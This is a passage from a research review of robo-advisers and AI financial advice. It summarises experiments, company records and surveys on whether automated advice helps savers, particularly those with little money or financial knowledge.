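|---|---|---|---|
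| Adjusted the portfolio in the right direction (share of weeks) | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Held B and C in balance | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Money in asset D, weeks 7–10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Held only cash in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Visited the site in week 10 | 36% | 42% | 56% |
| Average loss from poor choices | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

Advice alone was worth £4.63 to the average investor, and carrying it out automatically added another £2.82. Many people in the advice-only group evidently didn't make the changes the software suggested.

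The cash figures are less impressive than they look because the software never recommended holding only cash, so people in the automatic group who did nothing stayed invested. In the final week, 44% of that group didn't visit the site. Holding cash also wasn't always a mistake. For the most cautious category of investor, the best portfolio from week 4 onwards was 93% cash. By the experiment's formula, such an investor would have lost only about 55p by holding only cash for ten weeks, while someone indifferent to risk would have lost about £33.

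A more basic problem is that the loss measure assumes a single gamble revealed how much risk each person wanted. The software relied on the same gamble, so anyone who followed its advice had a loss of zero by definition. Someone who overrode the advice because they were more cautious than their gamble suggested would count as having made a mistake. Two results mostly avoid this problem. Advice worked about as well as automatic execution at keeping people out of asset D, which nobody should want, but automatic execution worked much better at getting them to balance B and C, as any cautious investor should.

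The stakes were also low. The researchers paid out the portfolios of 100 investors chosen at random, who received £20.38 on average. Across all 742 investors, that comes to less than £3 each for ten weeks of decisions. People may pay more attention to their own savings, which would reduce the advantage of automatic execution.

The main article does not split these effects by financial literacy, but it reports that answers to a numeracy question did not predict how far people strayed from the advice. In the automatic group, people strayed further after a week in which every risky asset lost money.

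Lambrecht and colleagues did not measure whether people felt in control. The automatic group visited the site most often, even though it had the least need to, and about two thirds of those visits were to check the portfolio or confirm the software's choice. The frequent visits could reflect interest or unease.

### Algorithm aversion and the cost of an override

Designers have a reason to let users override a tool even when its advice is better than the users' own judgment. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) used the title phrase for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical algorithm. They found that people were especially averse to an algorithm after seeing it perform.

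In the three studies of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers had people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. This held even when the adjustments were severely restricted, so having some control may matter more to people than having full control.

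Algorithm aversion is not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people preferred algorithmic judgment to human judgment, and studies of financial decisions have had mixed results. But as Lambrecht and his co-authors point out, for many small investors the actual choice is between an algorithm and no advice.

In *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023) measured what it costs to let people override an algorithm and how many more people choose to use the algorithm when they can. Their 409 participants, mostly students at the University of Pisa, traded three invented stocks up to three times a day. They spent one week trading alone and another with an algorithm, then chose whether to use the algorithm in a third week. Only some could override it. The experiment used two kinds of algorithm, an active one that followed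 the best available strategy and a passive one that made no trades.

In this market, a stock that had just risen was likely to be on an upward trend. People trading alone tended to wrongly sell stocks that had gained and keep those that had lost, a common habit that economists call the disposition effect. On a scale from −1 (always the wrong trade) to +1 (always the right one), people who traded alone in the first week scored 0.02. Those with the active algorithm scored 0.55 if they couldn't override it. Those who could override it scored 0.32 because they rejected 22% of its decisions, so they lost more than two fifths of the improvement over trading alone.

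In return, slightly more people adopted the tool when they could override it. For the third week, 43% chose the active algorithm with the override and 40% without it. For the passive algorithm, 37% chose it with the override and 27% without. Gaudeul and Giannetti report a clear preference for the override among people who had used the algorithm most recently. But across both algorithms and all participants, the gap is 7 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p is about 0.15 in a simple test).

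By a rough calculation, the override would have lowered the total benefit of the active algorithm. If adopters had gained as much in the third week as users did in the first, the average gain per person offered the tool would have been 0.21 without an override (40% adoption times a gain of 0.53) and 0.13 with one (43% times 0.30). In the British experiment, people with an automatic portfolio could also override it but kept most of the gain. They made one decision a week, while the Italian students had three chances a day to interfere.

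Of the 250 people who gave a reason for turning down the algorithm, 40% said they liked to keep control and 25% thought it would make their results worse. Among those who adopted it, 17% said it freed their mind and 14% said it freed up their time.

The people who most needed help were somewhat less likely to adopt the algorithm. Adoption was 32% in the quarter of participants with the strongest disposition effect and 41% in the quarter with the weakest. Luck had a larger influence on adoption, which was 31% among people whose own trades had turned out best and 46% among those whose trades had turned out worst. A week's results were weak evidence of anyone's skill, because even the best strategy made the right call only about 55% of the time.

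### Showing people the reasons for a risk score

An explanation might reassure people who are wary of an algorithm. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) tested this with customers of a leading French robo-adviser. Over 105 days, 3,856 people signed 4,645 contracts for a tax-favoured savings plan. Each had answered a questionnaire, which the software used to calculate a risk score between 2 and 10. A score of 2 led to a portfolio with 15% in shares, and a score of 10 to one entirely in shares. Customers could accept the recommended score or pick another.

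The robo-adviser showed some customers, chosen at random, a bar chart of the factors behind their score, such as their investment horizon, attitude to risk and likely need to withdraw money. The bars showed averages for everyone with the same score, so the chart described the typical customer with that score without explaining why a particular customer had received it. Two people with a score of 9 saw the same chart, even if one had scored 9 because of wealth and the other because of a willingness to take risks.

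Acceptance was about the same with the chart (55.3%) as without it (54.6%). The trial had enough contracts to rule out an increase of more than about 4 percentage points. In the debt trial, by contrast, explanations lowered take-up.

Most of the customers who rejected their score wanted more risk. Of 2,093 changes, 1,645 were upward, and many people went straight to the all-share portfolio. Boulu-Reshef and her co-authors suggest that these customers had already decided what they wanted, in which case a chart was unlikely to change their minds. Acceptance was higher among people using phones and among first-time users. The researchers did not assign people to devices, so phone users may have differed from other customers in other ways, but a quick tap to accept a score is weak evidence of careful thought.

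Based on questions about financial knowledge, the company classed 17% of the customers as uninitiated and 44% as beginners, and 19% had incomes below €30,000 a year. The researchers used two machine-learning methods to look for groups that responded differently to the chart. They found 119 contracts for which it seemed to raise acceptance. Only 9% of these belonged to people with less than €30,000 in wealth, compared with 20% of the contracts with no clear effect. The chart may therefore have raised acceptance less among poorer customers, but the evidence is weak because the pattern involves few contracts and was found by searching for differences.

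The trial has two other weaknesses. The researchers did not register their plan in advance, and they analysed only people who signed a contract. If the chart reassured some visitors enough to sign, or put others off, the acceptance rate would not show it.

### Pension advice from a chatbot

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested advice from general-purpose AI models on 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 who had workplace pensions and bore the investment risk themselves. Each participant divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their choice. A small bonus depended on how the final portfolio performed in a simulation.

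The recommendations came from two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were among the most advanced at the time of the experiment in spring 2024. Newer models might recommend different portfolios, but people's reactions to advice probably change more slowly than the models. Given the same product data, GPT-4 Turbo put 60% of the money into high-risk products and GPT-4o put 20%. Each participant saw one of these two fixed portfolios, chosen at random, without learning which model had produced it. Half also got a short paragraph explaining how the portfolio balanced stability against return.

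To measure how much of the difference in advice reached people's choices, the researchers placed every portfolio on a line between the two recommendations:

position = (A − C) · (P − C) ÷ (A − C) · (A − C)

A, C and P are the lists of eleven percentages in the aggressive, cautious and chosen portfolios, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The cautious recommendation has a position of 0 and the aggressive one 1. The gap between the two groups' average positions would have been 1 if everybody had copied the advice and about 0 if everybody had ignored it. After adjusting for people's initial choices, the gap was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43).

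People who saw the aggressive advice ended up with about 14 percentage points more of their money in high-risk products than people who saw the cautious advice. Their portfolios had a higher expected return, by 1.2 percentage points a year, and were more volatile, but there was no detectable difference in return per unit of risk. The researchers' choice of model therefore changed how much risk people took. Each model's advice also varied when the researchers repeated the same question 100 times. GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common portfolio 32 times and GPT-4o gave its most common one 16 times. Choi and colleagues warn that organisations using such systems could steer people toward more or less risk, intentionally or not.

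About 81% of people revised their portfolio, and nearly all of these moved toward the advice, but on average they went only about halfway. Some held back because they overrated their own choice. 27% believed their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, which was true for 3%. People who were wrong about this moved less of the way toward the advice. But they were asked about this after making their decision, so some may have been justifying it.

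The written rationale had no detectable effect. The share of the difference that reached final portfolios was 32% without it and 41% with it (p = 0.18). The data are compatible with anything from a 4-point decrease to a 22-point increase, so this is weaker evidence of no effect than the French result.

### Accepting advice and understanding it

These experiments mostly measure success by whether people follow the advice. That makes sense if the advice is right, as it was by design in the debt trial, but otherwise following it is a poor measure of competence.

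Suppose a chatbot advises 100 people, giving 80 of them good advice and 20 bad advice. Without an explanation, 60% of each group follow it, so 48 people follow good advice and 12 follow bad advice. A persuasive explanation raises the share to 75% in both groups, so 60 people follow good advice and 15 follow bad advice. If following bad advice costs a person more than four times what following good advice saves, the explanation does more harm than good, which is quite possible when someone's rent money is at stake.

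Now suppose a different explanation helps people judge the advice. Of the 80 people with good advice, 56 follow it, and of the 20 with bad advice, only 4 do. Acceptance is still 60%, the same as with no explanation, but 8 more people follow good advice and 8 fewer follow bad advice. Researchers who looked only at acceptance would conclude that the persuasive explanation worked and the informative one did nothing. For the same reason, the French result can't show whether the chart helped anybody understand their score.

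A better test includes some weaker advice and checks whether people can tell the difference. The Italian experiment did this almost by accident. Participants overrode 22% of the better algorithm's decisions and 12% of the passive one's, when they should have overridden the passive one more often. The better algorithm went against the disposition effect, so its advice probably felt wrong to the people it could help most.

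People can also feel that they understand a tool after learning very little about it. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to hand to an adviser. Some read about a robo-adviser with no quality guarantee, some about one with a safety certificate, and some about one mathematically proven to work correctly. A fourth group had a human adviser. The guarantees had no detectable effect on trust or on the average amount invested. But people who read about the mathematical proof rated their understanding of the system higher, averaging 3.30 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.95 for those given no guarantee.

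The description of the proof included a promise of reliable results but no explanation of how the software chose investments. Participants felt better informed about the system, but the researchers did not test whether participants could predict or question its recommendations. A tool that gave this feeling to a person with low financial literacy might raise their financial self-efficacy without making them better able to spot a mistake.

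### Savers with money to invest

None of these experiments focused on people in financial need. The French customers had savings to put into a plan. The Korean researchers excluded the unemployed, the self-employed and freelancers, and everyone who took part had a workplace pension. The Italian students may have had little money, but they were well educated and answered 2.4 of 3 financial literacy questions correctly on average. The German sample included some unemployed people, who had to imagine a large inheritance.

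The British sample was closest to the general population in income, but the researchers supplied the £50, and nobody could withdraw it before the ten weeks were over. This matters for the finding in favour of automatic execution, because when someone has to take money out to repair a car or cover a missed shift, automatic rebalancing can sell investments at a bad moment or leave too little cash. The software based its recommendation only on each person's choice of gamble, so someone with a year's wages in the bank would have been given the same portfolio as someone two weeks behind on the rent who chose the same gamble.

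## What the records of working investment services show

Most of the earlier experiments used imaginary balances or small sums, and lasted weeks at most. Company records cover real savings over months or years, but they have a weakness the experiments don't, because customers choose whether to join. Suppose a woman gets a raise, resolves to sort out her finances and signs up for a robo-adviser in the same month. If her portfolio then improves, the software may have caused it, or she might have improved it anyway. The studies below differ mainly in how they try to separate these two explanations.

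### A lower minimum deposit

On 7 July 2015, Wealthfront, then the largest independent robo-adviser in the United States, cut its minimum deposit from $5,000 to $500 without warning. It offered no human advisers. In *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, Reher and Sokolinski (2024) used its weekly deposit records to see who joined. They grouped 9,702 customers by liquid assets, which include cash, savings, shares, funds and retirement accounts, and compared them with the national distribution. The poorest fifth of Americans had less than $1,000 in liquid assets. The researchers call the next two fifths, with $1,000 to $42,000, the middle class, and everyone above them the upper class.

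About 15% of the customers who joined before the cut were middle class, compared with about 31% of those who joined after it. Almost no customers in either group came from the poorest fifth.

Robo-advisers were becoming more popular anyway, so a rise in middle-class membership after the cut might not have been entirely due to it. The researchers therefore used the upper class as a comparison group. The old minimum had seldom stopped wealthier people from joining, so the cut should have made little difference to them, while a rising stock market or favourable press would probably have affected both groups. Subtracting the upper-class change from the middle-class change removes whatever the two had in common. After the cut, the probability of joining rose by 14 to 15 percentage points more for the middle class than for the upper class.

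This method, called difference-in-differences, fails if the groups were already diverging or if something else affected only one of them. The gap between the groups was stable in the months before July 2015. Wealthfront ran a television campaign that summer, but it spent more in wealthier areas, and spending peaked just before the minimum was cut. The most convincing evidence is the size of the deposits. More than half of the earlier middle-class customers had started with exactly $5,000, which suggests that many would have preferred to put in less, and this cluster disappeared as soon as the minimum fell.

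The 14 to 15 points apply only to people who joined at some stage, not to all middle-class Americans. In a second set of records, which included people who had tried Wealthfront's free portfolio checker without becoming customers, the effect was 10.6 points. Reher and Sokolinski estimate that the cut roughly doubled the number of middle-class customers and raised the total number of customers by 13%. Few of the newcomers were just experimenting, as 98% kept their accounts open through February 2016 and 71% made further deposits.

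### What access was worth

Reher and Sokolinski built a life cycle model to estimate whether these people will be better off in old age, because eight months of deposits is too short a record to tell. The model calculates how a person would best save and invest from age 25 onwards.

Each year, the simulated person receives a wage that can rise, fall or occasionally drop to zero. They decide how much to spend and whether to keep the rest in a safe asset, a portfolio they manage themselves or the robo-adviser's portfolio, which requires a minimum investment. The computer works backwards from the last year of life, so that every earlier decision allows for what comes later. Both portfolios are modelled on real ones. Wealthfront's records included the outside investments of people who used its portfolio checker, most of whom held individual shares and actively managed funds. The robo-adviser's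 portfolios had an expected return about 2 percentage points higher than these outside investments and were much better diversified.

The researchers ran the model with each minimum and converted the difference into spending:

gain = (V₅₀₀ ÷ V₅₀₀₀)^(1 ÷ (1 − γ)) − 1

V is the person's expected lifetime satisfaction under each minimum. The number γ, set at 4, determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person spends more. With γ at 4, V is negative, so a ratio below 1 is an improvement. For example, a ratio of 0.977 gives a gain of 0.78%, so the lower minimum is worth as much to the person as spending 0.78% more every year.

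New middle-class customers gained 0.77% on average, or about $230 a year for someone who spends $30,000. Customers over 55 gained 1.68%, while those aged 35 or under gained 0.58% because most of them would have reached the old minimum within a few years. People with $1,000 to $6,000 gained more (1.21%) than people with $6,000 to $42,000 (0.52%).

These predictions come from a model in which everybody plans rationally, and they depend heavily on what people would have done otherwise. If the alternative was a target-date fund, the gain fell to 0.23%. A saver who already has a decent target-date fund through a workplace pension has much less to gain from a robo-adviser than somebody picking shares. Wealthfront's customers were also probably more sophisticated than most Americans. The researchers argue that less sophisticated people would gain more, because the software would give them the same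 portfolio but they would make worse choices on their own. That is a conjecture about people who mostly didn't join.

### Why cheaper investing does little for people without savings

The model also explains why the poorest fifth stayed away, without assuming that they distrusted or misunderstood the software. For someone with less than $1,000, a $500 deposit is more than half of what they could draw on if they lost their job. The simulated people build up a reserve before they take much risk, and for the poorest, even $500 is too much to put into a risky portfolio. Letting them borrow at consumer credit rates makes little difference, because the interest would cost more than the investments were likely to earn.

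Cutting the minimum to $1 would remove the barrier but wouldn't give people any savings to invest. An extra 2 percentage points of return is worth $10 a year on $500 and nothing on an empty account. People also can't earn that extra return on money they need for next month's rent, because they can't safely keep it in shares.

Fees can turn a small gain into a loss. Wealthfront charged nothing on balances below $10,000 at the time, so most of its less wealthy customers paid no management fee. Its competitor Betterment had no minimum but charged $3 a month on accounts under $10,000 unless the customer automatically invested $100 a month. Reher and Sokolinski calculate that this fee came to 7.2% a year on a $500 balance and 36% on a $100 balance.

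The table compares a flat fee of £3 a month with a percentage fee for two British savers. It uses the 2-point advantage in expected return from the American portfolios to estimate the benefit.

| Per year | £200 balance | £20,000 balance |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of £3 a month | £36 (18%) | £36 (0.18%) |
| Fee of 0.25% | £0.50 | £50 |
| Extra expected return of 2 points | £4 | £400 |

With the flat fee, the saver with £200 pays £36 for an expected benefit of £4. The balance would have to reach £1,800 before the benefit covered the fee. If the investments earned a steady 5% a year and the saver added nothing, the fee would empty the account in about six and a half years. Over the same period, the £20,000 account would grow to about £27,190, only £275 less than without the fee.

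The percentage fee is fairer to the saver, but 50p a year is unlikely to cover the cost of running an account, so providers have a reason to set minimums or flat fees. Wealthfront presented its lower minimum as a bet that small customers would eventually accumulate enough to become profitable. That bet is reasonable for a young software engineer, but not for somebody whose income barely covers the bills.

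### Small balances in French savings plans

A workplace plan avoids part of this problem, because the employer puts money into the account. In France, many employees receive part of their annual pay as a sum to divide among a set of funds. They can't normally withdraw it for five years, or in some plans until retirement. In August 2017, the asset manager Amundi introduced a robo-adviser for these plans. Employees answer questions about their attitude to risk, financial knowledge and time horizon, and the software proposes a mix of the funds already on the employer's list. An employee who accepts can still change the mix at any time. When the portfolio drifts too far from its target, the software emails the employee a suggested correction and makes the change only if the employee agrees.

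Bianchi and Brière (2026), in *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?*, followed subscribers' accounts from 2016 to mid-2021 and compared them with those of employees who started to sign up and then declined. Because these employees were interested enough to start, they are more similar to subscribers than employees who ignored the invitation. But they may still have differed from subscribers in ways that affected the outcome. If subscribers were more willing to take risks when they signed up, some of the effect attributed to the software would be due to that willingness. Brière works for Amundi, though the researchers report no material interest in the findings.

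The annual return of savers with small balances (€845) rose by 3.45 percentage points after they subscribed, compared with 2.03 points for savers with large balances (€16,800). These amounts mark the lowest and highest quarters of balances in the study. The paper calls the two groups poor and rich, but it measures only the balance in the plan, so a well-paid engineer who started last year could count as poor.

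The smaller percentage gain was worth more in euros. An extra 3.45% on €845 is €29 a year, while an extra 2.03% on €16,800 is €341. The tool therefore widened the gap in euro returns, even though it narrowed the gap in rates of return.

Much of the extra return came from taking more risk. Small savers raised the share of their money in equities by 6.8 percentage points, and large savers by 2.6. Share prices mostly rose over these years, despite sharp falls in late 2018 and early 2020. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) puts the average gain at 2.6 percentage points a year. A model in which expected returns change with market conditions gives about the same figure, but one that assumes constant expected returns gives only 0.5 to 1 point. The lower range is probably a safer guide to what savers should expect over several decades.

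The paper's headline figure on inequality, a 37% reduction in the gap between the returns of rich and poor savers, also relies on inflated subscription rates. It combines the gains with the probability of subscribing, taken to be 45% for small savers and 35% for large ones. But the sample included every subscriber and only about one in nine of the people who backed out, so subscribing looks far more common than it was. Correcting for this lowers the probabilities to roughly 9% and 6%, and the reduction in the gap to about 8%. Even this lower figure applies only to people who had begun to sign up. The equation used to estimate the gains also allows for changes over time only if they affect all savers equally. If small savers' returns were catching up anyway, the estimated gains from the software would include some of that improvement.

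Of the 646,884 French employees whose companies offered the service by November 2018, 189,918 began the process and 14,635, or 2.3%, subscribed. In the British debt trial, people accepted free help for three quarters of problems, whereas the French employees had to pay a fee based on their balance, fill in a questionnaire and hand over a decision about real savings. The records contain little about why the other 97.7% did not subscribe, and the average gain among subscribers is almost no guide to what the others would have gained.

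### Following the first proposal and the later alerts

Almost all of the increase in subscribers' equity share happened when they accepted the first proposal. Their average share then stayed close to the level the software had set. The starting recommendation matters a great deal, particularly for people who have never chosen investments before and may have no other idea of what is normal. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, count default settings and fee structures among the choices that determine whose interests a tool serves. A company can set a default to earn money for itself.

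A starting recommendation can also disadvantage people without anyone intending it. Amundi's software didn't take gender into account, and men and women earned similar returns before it was introduced. Women who subscribed then gained 1.97 points a year, while men gained 2.86. The software proposed fewer equities to women because their answers indicated a lower tolerance for risk. Bianchi and Brière suggest that low confidence in answering questions about finance may partly explain this. If so, anyone who doubts their ability to handle finances, man or woman, could end up with a more cautious portfolio than an equally knowledgeable but more confident colleague, though the study doesn't test that.

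The alerts provide better evidence that the software itself changed behaviour. The researchers knew the rule that triggered an alert, so they could work out when someone who had declined the service would have received one. They compared subscribers who got an alert with non-subscribers whose portfolios had drifted just as far. The average distance from the target share of equities was 6.2 percentage points, and subscribers moved about 4 points closer to their target than non-subscribers did. People's reasons for subscribing months earlier are unlikely to explain a change that began when the email alert arrived.

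If the software had made every correction automatically, subscribers would have earned only about 0.025 percentage points more a year, or €2.50 on €10,000. Automatic execution mattered more in the British investment experiment, where the advice-only group had to enter every portfolio by hand. The French subscribers had already let the software set up their portfolios, so ignoring an alert left them only slightly off target. Subscribers were less likely to follow the alerts when markets fell in late 2018 and early 2020, so leaving the corrections to them could cost them more in a long slump.

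### Who gained most at Vanguard

Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services was the largest robo-adviser in the world in 2019. It is a hybrid service in which a human adviser explains the plan before the customer signs up, and software then does the trading. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) studied 55,202 people who had managed their own Vanguard investments before joining the service between 2015 and 2017. Their average age was 64 and their median portfolio was worth $407,652. Even at the tenth percentile, a portfolio was worth about $85,000.

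Rossi and Utkus mainly compare each customer's portfolio six months before joining with their portfolio six months after. This rules out fixed differences between people, such as education, as an explanation, but customers may have joined just when they had decided to change something. Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive rather than causal. They also point out that an algorithm chose the new portfolios, so customers' own plans can't easily explain what those portfolios contained.

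After joining, people held 81% of their money in index funds, up from about 46%, and 2% in cash, down from 19%. Their expected annual return above the safe rate fell slightly, from 3.22% to 3.03%, but volatility fell by more. The Sharpe ratio, which divides this return by volatility, rose on average from 0.329 to 0.382. Annual fund costs dropped from 0.23% to 0.10%, but most customers also paid up to 0.30% for the service itself, so the combined cost could reach 0.40%.

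To find out who gained most, the researchers used boosted regression trees, a machine-learning method that splits customers into groups and can detect relationships that aren't straight lines. The share of a person's portfolio held in equities beforehand accounted for 78% of the model's predictive power, while age and sex hardly mattered. People with no equities gained most, with their Sharpe ratios rising by almost 0.3. The gain fell steeply as the equity share rose from zero to 10% and changed little beyond 40%.

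This isn't necessarily good news for poor households, even though they seldom own shares and keep what they have in cash. A retired couple with $400,000 in cash is missing out on returns, but a cleaner with $400 needs that money for emergencies. The model can't show whether customers with less money or knowledge gained more than the rest, because its 14 characteristics didn't include wealth, income or financial literacy.

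Customers also eventually spent less time on their investments. In the month they joined, they spent about 90 minutes more than usual on the website. This difference disappeared within two months, and they later spent about 30 minutes a month less than before, or six hours a year. Rossi and Utkus value this at roughly $450 a year, based on an hourly wage of $72. For someone who earns $15 an hour, six hours would be worth $90, and people with no investments would save no time. A tool that saved them six hours of calls to creditors would be more useful, but these records don't cover tools of that kind.

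### Whether customers learn from a robo-adviser

If people learn from a robo-adviser, the investments they still choose for themselves should improve. Most providers can't see those investments. Ant Group can, because its robo-adviser, BangNiTou ("help you invest"), is part of the Chinese payment app Alipay, where many customers also buy funds on their own. BangNiTou is a joint venture with Vanguard. *Beyond Performance*, by Hao, Hu and colleagues, uses a random sample of 100,000 people from about a million who registered in the second half of 2020. One of the researchers works for Ant Group.

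These customers had much less money than Vanguard's. Their median assets were 24,272 yuan, about $3,500, and their average age was 31. They could start with 1,000 yuan or less, around $140, and paid no more than 0.5% a year in fees. They were closer to ordinary small savers than the customers in the American studies were, though the study doesn't show that they had low incomes.

After people joined the robo-adviser, the portfolios they managed themselves became more diversified than those of similar people who hadn't joined. The people who joined were also less prone to biases such as assuming that recent returns would continue. Their portfolio management improved by 15% to 20% of one standard deviation, a measure of the usual variation between investors. Their choice of individual funds improved much less. Hao and colleagues suggest that companies selling funds may promote the ones that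 appeal to investors' biases, which would counteract anything investors learned from the robo-adviser.

People who join may already be trying to learn about investing, perhaps from a course or a friend. To deal with this, the researchers used pop-up adverts that Alipay had shown to randomly selected users. Suppose, for example, that 60 of 1,000 people who see the advert join, compared with 40 of another 1,000 who don't see it. If the first group later holds an average of 3.02 funds per person and the second 3.00, the advert raised joining by 2 percentage points and holdings by 0.02 funds. Dividing 0.02 by 0.02 gives one extra fund for each person who joined because of the advert. Economists call the advert an instrumental variable. The effects estimated this way were in the same direction as those from the simpler comparison, but larger.

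The method works only if the advert affects people's investments solely by getting them to join. An advert that praised diversification could teach people to diversify even if they didn't join. Dividing by the small share of people the advert persuades to join would greatly magnify even a slight effect like this. The estimate also applies only to people whom an advert could persuade to join.

It is less clear what the customers learned. Those who read BangNiTou's quarterly reports bought more of the funds it held and sold more of the funds it was selling. Hao and colleagues regard this imitation as an advantage because copying a portfolio is easier than applying a principle. They may be right, but customers can copy a diversified portfolio without knowing why they should diversify. The study did not test customers' knowledge, and its records end in March 2021, at most nine months after anyone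 joined.

The British debt trial found that using the tool produced no extra learning, but it tested something different. Its users then faced new debts without the tool, so the earlier answers helped only if they had worked out the rule behind them. BangNiTou's customers still had access to the service, so they could look at its portfolio every day, read its tips and buy the same funds themselves. The effect was stronger among people who used the app more, although those people may also have been keener to learn. Neither study shows that people who once used a tool can handle an unfamiliar decision after losing it.

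*Do robots make us better investors?*, a summary from the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE Reflect, 2025), claims more than the French evidence supports when it states that combining an algorithm with human oversight improves both returns and financial skills. The underlying study measured returns, logins and trades. Bianchi and Brière write that their data don't allow them to explore in detail whether keeping control makes people more financially capable in the long run.

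### Debts elsewhere and what a login means

An investment company's records cover only the money that customers keep with it. Rossi and Utkus therefore used estimates of customers' total wealth from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. The estimates were clearly rough, because for one customer in ten, the assets held at Vanguard came to at least 240% of the person's estimated total. The researchers repeated their analysis for customers who seemed to keep most of their wealth at Vanguard and got almost the same result. But the estimates covered deposits and investments, not debts. This omission is probably minor for someone with $400,000, but it could reverse the conclusion for someone with $500, because a customer who deposits $500 after skipping a credit card payment appears in the records as a new investor with a well-diversified portfolio.

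These studies also didn't measure whether customers felt more capable or more in control after joining, and behaviour is a poor substitute for that. French subscribers logged in about 0.28 times a month more than before, on an average of one, and spent longer on the site. Bianchi and Brière treat this as a benefit, since many savers neglect their portfolios. Vanguard's customers eventually spent less time on their portfolios, and Rossi and Utkus also count that as a benefit. Both could be right, because the French service sent alerts for people to respond to and Vanguard's didn't. But as in the British investment experiment, frequent visits could reflect interest or worry, and a saver who never checks may trust the software or have given up.

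## Surveys, interviews and studies of shame

Surveys and interviews can show how people feel about automated advice, including people who never signed up for it, if respondents know their own motives and are willing to describe them. Those conditions are hard to meet when the subject is debt, which many people find shameful.

### Who wants a robo-adviser

In *The roles of financial capability and social influence*, Ali, Gilbert and Kapitan (2026) surveyed 983 New Zealand adults to find out whether robo-advisers appeal most to people who lack the knowledge or confidence to invest alone. Participants watched a 35-second video, made by the researchers, about what robo-advisers do and how they can help. They then answered questions about their finances and rated their intention to use a robo-adviser from 1 to 7.

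The researchers gave each person a score out of 20 for financial capability. Half of the score came from people's ratings of their own knowledge and ability, a quarter from a 13-question quiz and a quarter from their financial habits. The researchers used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar answers, to sort participants by capability, trust in financial institutions, attitudes to technology and experience with financial products.

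| Group | Share of sample | Financial capability (out of 20) | Openness to new technology (out of 7) | Intention to use a robo-adviser (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 7.3% | 11.98 | 2.06 | 1.88 |
| Financially Vulnerable | 13.9% | 7.78 | 3.54 | 2.76 |
| Traditionalists | 47.4% | 12.35 | 4.16 | 3.20 |
| Financially Engaged | 9.2% | 12.53 | 4.23 | 3.98 |
| Capable Traditionalists | 14.1% | 15.11 | 5.43 | 4.47 |
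| Financially Confident | 8.0% | 14.81 | 5.66 | 6.00 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that financial capability supports adoption of robo-advice, and that robo-advice doesn't make up for a lack of capability. The low interest of the Financially Vulnerable group fits this. But the groups rank in exactly the same order on intention to use robo-advice as on openness to new technology, and only roughly the same order on capability. Sceptics were much more capable than the Financially Vulnerable group but even less interested. Capable Traditionalists had the highest capability but were far less interested than the Financially Confident. Openness to new technology may matter as much as financial capability, and the survey can't show that teaching people about money would make them want robo-advice.

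Use was even more concentrated than interest. Only 47 people used a robo-adviser. Based on the group percentages, about 35 of them were Financially Confident and about three were Financially Vulnerable.

Lack of money kept more people from investing than lack of knowledge did. Of the 391 people who didn't invest, 309 said they didn't have enough money. In the Financially Vulnerable group, 62% gave this reason, while 34% said nobody had taught them how to invest. Lack of money also kept the poorest Americans from joining Wealthfront after it cut its minimum deposit.

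Low income and low capability overlapped only partly. About 27% of people with household incomes below NZ$50,000 were Financially Vulnerable, compared with 7% of those with NZ$100,000 or more. But 17% of people with incomes of NZ$25,000 to NZ$50,000 were Financially Engaged, a larger share than in any other income band. This group was mostly young, and nine in ten already invested.

Ali and colleagues suggest using social media and influencers to reach people who have been left out. In the Financially Vulnerable group, people who felt more influenced by friends, family and the media were more interested in robo-advisers. But the link was about as strong in several other groups, and the same marketing could just as easily sell a bad product.

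### Measured and self-rated knowledge

Earlier studies conflict on whether financial literacy makes people more or less likely to use a robo-adviser. Aristei and Gallo cite Fan and Chatterjee, who found that American investors who scored higher on measures of financial knowledge were less likely to use one. They also cite Isaia and Oggero, who found that young Italians with more knowledge were more interested in using one. Ali and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 41 studies that found no significant difference in adoption by financial literacy.

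Some of these studies asked about interest in automated advice and others about use of it, which may explain part of the disagreement. Another part probably comes from treating what people know and what they think they know as the same thing.

Suppose Marta and Luca each get three of seven quiz questions right, but Marta rates her financial skills 4 out of 5 and Luca rates his 2. Since they know about the same amount, the difference in their ratings mostly reflects confidence. Marta is more likely to try an unfamiliar service because she expects to cope with it. Now suppose Elena and Paolo both rate themselves 3, but Elena gets six questions right and Paolo gets two. They are equally confident, but Elena needs advice less and may find more to object to in it.

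The Italian survey described earlier fits both comparisons. People were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to use robo-advice often or very often for each additional correct answer, and about 2 points more likely for each step up the five-point self-rating. Knowledgeable people tend to rate themselves more highly, so the two effects partly cancel out in any study that measures only one. Fan and Chatterjee found the same pattern among American investors.

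The New Zealand capability score adds quiz answers and self-ratings together, so it can't show which of them made people interested. Its results could be consistent with the Italian ones if confidence attracts people to robo-advisers and knowledge puts them off.

It is less clear why knowledge would put people off. Aristei and Gallo suggest that knowledgeable people may find the software's reasoning too opaque, be more reluctant to share personal data or feel more at ease with human advisers. People with little knowledge and a lot of confidence are the most likely to use the software and may be among the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

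Italians who struggled to cover their expenses were more likely to use robo-advice, and so were those with more than €1,750 a month in disposable income. A study that used low income as a stand-in for money trouble would miss the link between money trouble and robo-advice use.

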